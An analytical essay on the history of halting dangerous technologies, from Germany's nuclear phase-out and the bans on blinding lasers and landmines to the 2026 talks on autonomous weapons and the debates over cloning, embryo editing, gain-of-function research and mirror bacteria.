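Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies during its invasion of Ukraine, the government kept the reactors running through the winter and closed them on 15 April 2023.

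The five months after Fukushima ended a much longer process. Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956. The first credible warning was arguably a 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. By the late 1980s reactors supplied about a third of West Germany's electricity, so the technology was well entrenched. Germany first decided to halt nuclear power in 2000, 43 years after the warning, and the first rules took effect in 2002. The government weakened them in 2010 and restored them in 2011.

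### Was the German exit a mistake?

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The three economists trained a model on hourly records from German power plants to predict how much electricity each plant produces under given conditions. They then compared what happened between 2011 and 2019 with a simulation in which the closed reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewable energy.

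An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. That version put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, well above the published range, so its estimate of deaths may also be too high. Burning more coal also raised Germany's carbon emissions, although the European Union's cap on emissions from power stations limited the effect on the European total.

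A rough calculation shows how large the risk would have to be to justify these losses. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years in total, with two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one for every 7,500 reactor-years. Germany had closed ten reactors by 2018, and at that rate ten reactors would have one such accident every 750 years. At €3 billion a year, closing them pays only if an accident would cost more than

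3 × 750 = €2,250 billion,

which is well over half of Germany's annual output. At €8 billion a year the figure is €6,000 billion. By comparison, the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl cost about $68 billion, though this leaves out many of the accident's other costs.

Radiation from Fukushima has also done less harm than many people feared. *Resilient Design in Nuclear Energy* (2023) cites international investigations that found no direct radiation deaths among residents. More than 60 hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during or after a badly organised evacuation.

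Supporters of Germany's nuclear exit have several good replies. Two accidents are too few to establish a reliable rate. Fukushima happened in a rich, technically advanced country whose experts had thought such a disaster extremely unlikely, so Germans had reason to distrust similar assurances about their own plants. Deschenes (2022) accepts in *Out of phase* that the benefits are hard to measure, because they are accidents that do not happen and nuclear waste that nobody has to store. The policy also had lasting democratic support. In a 2015 survey, four years after Fukushima, 81% of Germans favoured it.

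The exit largely restored a compromise that the companies had accepted in 2000, so it is also unfair to call it pure panic. But the sudden policy changes in 2010 and 2011 caused needless expense. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, partly for investments they had made expecting their reactors to run longer.

Supporters can add that coal killed people and that the government could have closed coal plants faster, but these are arguments for closing the coal plants first. Germany did not pass a law to end coal power until 2020, and the law allowed some plants to run until 2038. Each reactor that stayed open in the meantime would have replaced coal or imported electricity.

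Germany's three-month moratorium was a sensible precaution because it cost little, could be reversed, and gave engineers time to check the plants. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German reactors were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been, although some of the older ones had little protection against aircraft crashes. That finding could have justified closing the weakest plants or making their owners improve them, but not shutting sound reactors while coal plants stayed open, which on the available evidence was a mistake.

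Downs's cycle helps explain why such a mistake is hard to correct. The law passed at the height of public alarm, before people had felt its drawbacks, and it stayed in force when attention moved on. A reactor accident is also a single, memorable event, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Similarly, Korzekwa notes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but not for refusing something useful.

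### When a shock leads to a treaty

The Option Space examined these accidents, the ozone hole and several epidemics in order to judge whether an AI disaster would lead to an international agreement. It concludes that a warning shot is most likely to produce a treaty if five conditions already hold:

- an existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together
- the cause of the harm is clear
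- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a workable solution is available.

The three accidents and the COVID-19 pandemic compare roughly as follows:

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Available solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
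| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | Weak | Partly | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Agreement after more than three years |

The list is useful for planning, because governments can build institutions and draft proposals before a disaster, but it is weaker as a prediction. The Option Space drew its conditions from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, and it acknowledges that the conditions overlap. "Aligned politics" is especially hard to judge in advance, since the best evidence that governments were willing to agree is often the agreement itself.

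The COVID-19 pandemic is a harder test than Chernobyl because it did far more harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed, and every country suffered. In December 2021, WHO members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one in May 2025, without the United States. The treaty gives the WHO no power to enforce it. Governments also postponed the most contentious part, the rules for sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them.

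Sharing vaccines was difficult because wealthy countries had bought much of the early supply for their own people, and a strong agreement would have meant giving some of it up in the next pandemic. The dispute over the virus's origin damaged relations between the United States and China, but it does not explain this difficulty. The five conditions leave out how much a treaty requires. The Chernobyl conventions required almost nothing and took five months, whereas the Montreal Protocol, which forced companies to stop making a profitable product, came thirteen years after the first warning.

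## 1986 to 2026: blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons

Under the Montreal Protocol, companies had to give up a product they could replace. Giving up a weapon is harder for an army, because its enemies may keep theirs. Governments have still banned some weapons since 1986, including lasers designed to blind, which no army had yet used in battle, and anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, began in 2014 and have not produced a ban.

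The laser ban and the talks on autonomous weapons both fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

### The laser ban of 1995

A laser needs little power to blind someone. The eye focuses the beam onto a spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, making it up to 100,000 times more intense. A beam too weak to burn skin can therefore destroy a person's sight from a kilometre away, and doctors cannot repair the damage. By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

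In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution for an international Red Cross conference that would have declared blinding lasers contrary to the laws of war. It failed because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes those laws, then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 at which engineers, officers, lawyers and eye doctors examined the danger.

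Campaigners had no victims to show, so they argued by analogy. A 1994 ICRC pamphlet compared blinding lasers with the poison gas of the First World War. Most soldiers blinded by gas had recovered their sight, so the comparison understated the harm lasers could do. Campaigners also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none still blinded them.

In early 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised the ZM-87 for sale, a tripod-mounted laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. The US Army was preparing to produce a laser that fitted onto a rifle. Its official purpose was to disable enemy gunsights, but it could also blind anyone looking through them. The campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes.

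The Pentagon had resisted a ban for years, but on 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and announced support for negotiations. The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September and adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and the US Army cancelled its rifle laser.

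In the earlier notation, E came in the spring and summer of 1995, when governments could read the sales brochures. C would have come once armies had bought the lasers and trained soldiers to use them, perhaps only a year or two later. D was a matter of months because the conference was already scheduled and diplomats had discussed the subject for nine years. Without that preparation, the ban would probably have come too late.

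### What the armies gave up

Scharre and Lamberth's history of arms control helps explain why the ban has held. They argue that success depends on whether governments want a ban and whether one can work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and give the most weight to military value. A workable ban needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, rules that armies can follow in combat, and some way to see whether others comply. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

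Blinding lasers did well on most of these tests. Armies already had other ways to kill or wound the soldiers they might have blinded. The injury was permanent and horrifying, and a rule against deliberate blinding was easy to understand. The Pentagon also had reason to worry that a cheap Chinese weapon would blind American soldiers. The protocol has no inspectors, but soldiers who lost their sight in a war would be hard to hide.

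Critics can fairly object that armies gave up very little. The protocol bans using or transferring, but not making, lasers designed to permanently blind the naked eye, including eyes behind ordinary glasses. Armies may still attack optical equipment with lasers, even if this blinds someone looking through a gunsight. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, as American troops did at checkpoints in Iraq.

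The ban still had value, even though this objection explains why it was possible. Armies gave up little partly because no unit had yet built its tactics around the weapon. Had blinding lasers become common, each army would have wanted them because its enemies had them. But acting early is not enough by itself. The American military had built its plans around missiles with multiple warheads before the first one flew, and it refused to give them up.

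### Explosive bullets and balloons

Governments have only occasionally restricted a weapon before it was widely used in battle. Engineers first designed explosive bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 they had a version that could explode inside a person. Russia offered to give them up if others did, and in 1868 nineteen European states agreed in St Petersburg not to use them in wars with one another. Britain had insisted on limiting the ban to such wars, which left it free to fire explosive bullets in its colonies.

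In the 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded on impact. Britain argued that the 1868 agreement did not apply because the new bullets did not explode. Other governments replied that the bullets caused the same kind of wound, and in 1899 a conference at The Hague banned them. Some delegations supported the ban mainly because it would hurt Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

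The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because delegates expected someone to invent a balloon that could drop them accurately. In 1907 France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing the ban because each had made progress in aviation. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now supported an extension, fearing that aircraft would threaten its navy. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane was in 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey. Governments did not formally agree on rules for attacking ground targets from the air until 1977.

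Some scholars of international relations conclude from the bullets, the balloons and the lasers that early rules are worth making even if they fail at first, because later negotiators can extend their principles to similar weapons. These scholars acknowledge that nobody can be sure early on how a weapon will develop, and that the danger seems hypothetical when there are no victims. But they argue that lawmakers can correct a badly drawn rule later.

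The history of bullets supports their argument well, but the history of bombing supports it only weakly. Bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the 78 years between the balloon ban and the 1977 rules. Early disapproval did make governments feel they had to explain themselves. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it said the factories were making poison gas. But this pressure did not stop the bombing. Preserving a principle for later use is a real benefit, but a small one if the harm happens first.

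### Fourteen months to a mine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a wire, and remains dangerous for decades after the soldiers have left. Armies laid millions of them in the Second World War and in later conflicts from Vietnam to Angola. Experts were discussing restrictions in the 1970s, and the CCW included a weak protocol on mines from the start. By the mid-1990s, the ICRC estimated that mines were killing or maiming about 24,000 people a year, mostly civilians.

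In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. CCW members strengthened their protocol in May 1996 but still allowed armies to use mines that metal detectors could find. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to a conference in Ottawa. As it ended on 5 October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

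The Ottawa process was fast because it had no consensus rule. Governments that rejected a complete ban could stay away, and those that took part in the final negotiations in Oslo could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, and left when the others refused. The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

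The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, though the clearance deadline can be extended. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Willing governments needed only 14 months to agree on the treaty, but it came decades too late for most victims. Russia, China and the United States never joined. The treaty seems to have influenced some countries outside it, and the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991. Monitors recorded about 3,500 casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives in 2013, probably a large decline from the ICRC's earlier estimate, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. By 2024 the number had risen to more than 6,000.

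### Russia's neighbours leave the treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its territory of Kaliningrad, and they said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their own defence more urgent. The Finnish parliament voted for withdrawal by 157 to 18. Norway also borders Russia but remained a member.

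Members can leave by giving six months' notice, but a country at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban just when they might use mines. Finland and the others avoided this restriction by leaving in peacetime. Ukraine could not, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

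Finland did not join the mine ban treaty until 2012, because mines help a small army defend a border more than 1,300 kilometres long. The ban lasted thirteen and a half years there and more than twenty in the three Baltic states. These governments had accepted it when an attack seemed unlikely, and they reconsidered after the threat grew and Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. According to Scharre and Lamberth, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in war more than international disapproval does. Russia had never joined the treaty, so its neighbours could not expect it to show similar restraint.

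The treaty has not collapsed, since about 160 countries remain members. Two of the withdrawing countries, Finland and Poland, had each destroyed about a million mines and would have to buy or make new ones. A halt that destroys stocks therefore gives governments some time to reconsider before they rearm. But a treaty that omits a dangerous neighbour may last only as long as that neighbour seems unlikely to attack.

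### Weapons that choose their own targets

Some weapons have long been able to attack without a human decision. Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives onto it. Few people objected, because both weapons target machines in narrow circumstances. In 2012 campaigners warned that armies would soon build weapons that selected human targets, and called for a ban before that happened.

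The war in Ukraine has since given armies a strong reason to want more autonomy, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Engineers therefore let software finish the attack. Many drones there now steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person has usually chosen the target, so these drones are only partly autonomous. Israel's army used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the United States used AI tools in its war with Iran.

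A UN report found that drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. But only some of those drones were even semi-autonomous, so the figure is mainly evidence of the harm drones do and cannot show how much harm comes from letting weapons strike without a human decision. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones capable of striking independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

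CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. *Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that 40 countries wanted new law by the time of the CCW review conference in December 2021, but that Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to prevent negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten days of further discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch urged supporters of a ban to negotiate elsewhere, as they had done on mines.

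In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said he wanted negotiations finished by then, though the Los Angeles Times describes 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) did not adopt his target. They asked an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. In March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, conceded that governments would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, ThePrint reported.

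The experts finished on 5 September. Their report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States had insisted on deletions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or requires them to be predictable, reliable and explainable. Even so, 76 countries now supported negotiations, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128).

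### What the November 2026 conference decided

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, without a great power leading them. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

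The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, its supporters were making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

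The conference therefore told an expert group to spend two years developing an instrument by consensus, which means any member can block the result, and to recommend its legal status. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The decision doesn't ban any weapon or commit anyone to negotiate a ban. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expected the work to establish which weapons existing law already forbids and which it allows with restrictions, according to The Times of Israel's *Countries at Geneva conference open path to pact on ‘killer robots’*. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

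Nakamitsu called the decision a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which was limited to elements of an instrument. But the majority had asked for a treaty and got another set of talks under the same veto.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, diplomats who spoke to *The Guardian* accused the Russian delegation of deliberately stalling and said the Americans were looking for a compromise. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those preferring a voluntary agreement. Russian obstruction was enough to block the treaty, but several other producers of advanced weapons would have been reluctant to sign one even without it.

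### Why lasers were easier

The dates of the three cases show how differently they began:

| Weapon | First credible warning | First working demonstration | Entrenchment | Decision to halt | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | By the early 1990s | Never | October 1995 | July 1998 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1970s | Before 1945 | 1940s | September 1997 | March 1999 |
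| Autonomous weapons | 2012 | 1980, for ship defence | Under way by 2026 | None | None |

Military value explains the results better than early warning alone, because campaigners also warned about autonomous weapons that attack people when armies still had few of them. A blinding laser added little to what a soldier could do with a rifle, whereas a drone that can find its target despite jamming may decide a battle. By the 1990s many governments had concluded that mines were not worth the civilian deaths. Those that still valued mines highly stayed out of the treaty, and some members left when their need for mines grew.

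Autonomy is also harder to define than a mine. A drone that needs its operator's approval before an attack may need only a software update to attack without that approval, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Opponents of a treaty add that humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. It does, but commanders can't be sure of obeying it with a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

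Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that governments might prohibit particular uses. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the best place to start, because it would be clearer than a general ban on autonomy and would still allow autonomous ship defences. Such a ban would have been easier to agree between 2014 and 2021, before armies in Ukraine learned the value of self-guiding drones. Russia and the United States would probably have refused even then, so supporters would have had to negotiate it outside the CCW.

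They can still do so. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Geneva conference that governments could agree on a treaty in 15 months, and the Ottawa process had taken only 14. A treaty among willing countries could discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable, as the mine ban did. But it would not bind the armies that most want autonomous weapons, and Russia's neighbours have just shown that they will not give up a useful weapon indefinitely while Russia keeps it. Supporters should start negotiating that treaty anyway, without waiting for the CCW to finish in 2028, because each year more armies will come to depend on the weapons it would ban.

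## 1997 to 2026: human cloning, gene-edited embryos, dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

Armies already wanted self-guiding weapons when diplomats began to discuss banning them, but some calls for a halt in biology have come at an earlier stage. Governments began to ban human cloning before anyone could clone a person. Scientists have urged that no one make mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, at least a decade before most experts think anyone could. A halt this early has few opponents with money or jobs at stake, but people still have to agree on what to forbid. Since 1997, disagreements about this have prevented one treaty and delayed research that few people considered dangerous.

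### Human cloning

In February 1997 a Scottish team announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's body cell. The researchers had put the cell's nucleus into an egg stripped of its own nucleus, and another sheep had carried the embryo to birth. James Watson had warned in a 1971 magazine article that somebody would eventually try to clone people. Dolly made this a practical possibility, although she was the only lamb to result from 277 eggs.

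Ten days after the announcement, President Clinton barred federal funding for the cloning of human beings. He also asked privately funded researchers to hold off, and the biotechnology industry's association agreed. A national commission had ninety days to examine the ethics. According to Herzog and Parson, its members struggled to agree on moral principles, so they condemned the cloning of children largely because of the health risks to the child. They recommended banning it by law for three to five years. Herzog and Parson point out that this argument is weak because such risks tend to decline as science progresses.

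Congress never passed a law against human cloning. A Senate bill of 1998 would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep, even if researchers wanted only the embryo's cells and would never implant it in a womb. Drug companies, medical organisations and scientists campaigned against this ban on research cloning, and opponents blocked the bill with a filibuster. The Food and Drug Administration had meanwhile declared that nobody could legally try to clone a person without its approval.

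European governments agreed on a narrower rule. On 12 January 1998, less than eleven months after the news about Dolly, the Council of Europe opened a protocol for signature that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Each country may decide what counts as a "human being", so governments that disagreed about embryos could sign the same text. The protocol entered into force in March 2001.

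### The cloning treaty that failed

France and Germany tried to repeat this worldwide. In 2001 they proposed a binding United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning (the birth of cloned children) and wanted to leave research cloning for later. Both had already banned research cloning at home, but they knew other countries would not do the same.

The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted a treaty against both kinds of cloning. By the autumn of 2002 they had the support of about 40 countries, enough to prevent a consensus, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. Belgium and other supporters of research cloning then hardened their position too, proposing a text that would expressly allow it, which the French and German draft had not addressed. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter,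 and the chance of a binding treaty was gone.

In February 2005 the committee instead approved a non-binding declaration, by 71 votes to 35 with 43 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The speeches recorded in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) show how much agreement the negotiators had failed to use. Britain, China, France, Singapore and Sweden all condemned reproductive cloning but voted against the text. Norway, which prohibited both kinds of cloning, also voted against it because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. China and Britain said the declaration would not change what their scientists were allowed to do.

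Those who insisted on the wider ban believed it was wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it, and under a treaty that forbade only births, most cloned embryos would still have been destroyed. They also expected more countries to join them once formal negotiations began. But the French and German proposal would have left every country free to ban research cloning, so its opponents gave up a treaty against cloned babies and gained no protection for embryos. The dispute mattered less after 2007, when scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells, which removed much of the reason to clone embryos for research.

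The failure did little harm. Many countries passed their own bans, and by 2026 there was still no confirmed birth of a cloned person, although researchers in Shanghai had cloned monkeys with the method used for Dolly. Hardly anyone has a strong reason to clone a child, so the halt has needed little enforcement.

### Gene-edited embryos

More people have a reason to edit an embryo's genes than to clone a person, because some parents carry serious inherited diseases. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen sequence and is cheap and fairly easy to use. Changes made to an early embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants. More than a dozen European countries had outlawed such heritable changes under a 1997 convention, but the United States, Britain and China were not parties to it.

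In March 2015 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg, the organiser of the Asilomar conference, urged colleagues not to use CRISPR on embryos intended for pregnancy. A month later a Chinese team reported the first edited human embryos, which it had chosen because they could not develop into babies. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use.

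The organisers did not say who would decide whether these conditions had been met. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases if they were strictly overseen and no reasonable alternative existed. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took this as encouragement. On 25 November 2018, days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the public learned that he had edited the embryos of twin girls who had since been born. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

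He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls faced an unknown risk for very little benefit. His edits also did not match the natural mutation he wanted to copy.

Only a few laboratories could splice DNA in 1974, and most of them shared a funder, whereas thousands had CRISPR by 2018. He Jiankui raised his own money, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and some advised him against them, but none raised the alarm in public. A summit had issued a statement, but it did not name anyone they could report him to.

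Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade what He Jiankui did, but they carried no serious penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. China then changed its criminal law. The change took effect in March 2021, 27 months after the world heard about the twins, and anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now go to prison for up to seven years in the most serious cases.

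In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, among them Berg and two of CRISPR's pioneers, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on births from edited embryos. They suggested that governments pledge to allow no such births for perhaps five years. After that a country could go ahead if it first gave public notice, consulted others and judged that its own citizens broadly agreed. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium. No treaty followed, and in May 2025 three gene- and cell-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

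By then investors had become interested. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive, which raised about $30 million, and Manhattan Genomics announced research on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Both said they would establish safety before attempting a pregnancy. They cannot lawfully attempt one in the United States, because a clause that Congress has added to the yearly budget since December 2015 stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. Britain also forbids it, but a company can look for a country with weaker rules, and American journalists reported in 2025 that Preventive had considered doing so.

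The American clause is broader than it needs to be, because it also blocks a treatment in which doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, with those of a donor. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies conceived with it. Congress would do better to permit this treatment and turn the yearly ban on editing into an ordinary statute with a review date, before the start-ups have customers.

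### Making viruses more dangerous

The call to halt experiments on dangerous viruses came after researchers had done them. A committee of the US National Research Council had recommended in 2003 that experts review work likely to make germs more dangerous before it began. In 2011 flu researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could pass between mammals. Such work became known as gain-of-function research. Supporters say it helps them recognise and prepare for the next pandemic, while critics fear that an accident or theft could start one.

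In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 leading flu researchers stopped this work for sixty days. They later extended the pause indefinitely, then ended it in January 2013 for countries that had approved safety guidelines, which the United States had not yet done. Herzog and Parson note that a risk assessment requested by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was unfinished. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called the year's discussions "an academic exercise of self-justification". Outsiders had little reason to trust the result, because the researchers who wanted to do the experiments had decided when to stop and restart them.

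The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014. After several safety lapses at federal laboratories, it suspended funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible. The suspension affected only about two dozen experiments. Officials expected to need about a year to write new rules, but the pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017, when they replaced it with case-by-case review.

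Some virologists complained that the pause was too broad and held up routine work on vaccines. It also had gaps. NIH officials decided that it did not cover a bat coronavirus project the agency was funding in Wuhan, because they did not expect the work to make the viruses more dangerous to mammals. There is no proof that this project had anything to do with COVID-19, but the decision shows why any such rule is hard to apply, since officials have to predict the result of an experiment before they know whether the rule covers it.

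The pandemic brought pressure for stricter rules. In May 2024 the Biden administration extended special reviews to more studies, though to fewer than many scientists had feared, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to begin on 6 May 2025 but did not take effect as planned. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 rules within 120 days (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service. Experts cited by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found the order's wording vague and too broad.

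The United States Government (2026) dated its replacement policy 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. The policy drops the old list of regulated germs and covers any biological agent. Agencies may not fund research that both is likely to make an agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If scientists think a project might come close to meeting these conditions, an independent board must review it. Those who break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

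Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long asked for tighter control, thinks agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The first results suggest that excessive strictness is the more likely error. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported that the NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

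Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the flagged projects stay suspended until the agencies have issued guidance and set up their reviews. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Scientists whose projects pose little danger therefore have to wait for officials to finish these steps, much as American biologists did between 1976 and 1979.

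The policy also leaves a large gap, because it governs only institutions that take federal money. According to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. A narrower definition, limited to germs that could spread widely and that doctors could not easily control, would have been a better basis for such a law. With that definition, Congress could apply the ban to every laboratory in the country without stopping research on tuberculosis. The 2024 rules came closer to it.

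### Mirror bacteria

The same policy of July 2026 forbids federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which do not exist. Many molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

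Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other microbes that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might evade both immune systems and predators. If it got out of a laboratory, it could infect people, animals and crops and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

Scientists had raised such worries as early as 1992, as BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* notes, but nobody had studied them thoroughly. In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published an analysis in *Science*, with a long technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. As with the Berg letter, some of the people asking for the work to stop stood to gain from it. Some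 of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they include recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded for that purpose in 2019.

Support for a halt has grown quickly. Nearly 100 people signed a similar statement at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, then moving to regulation.

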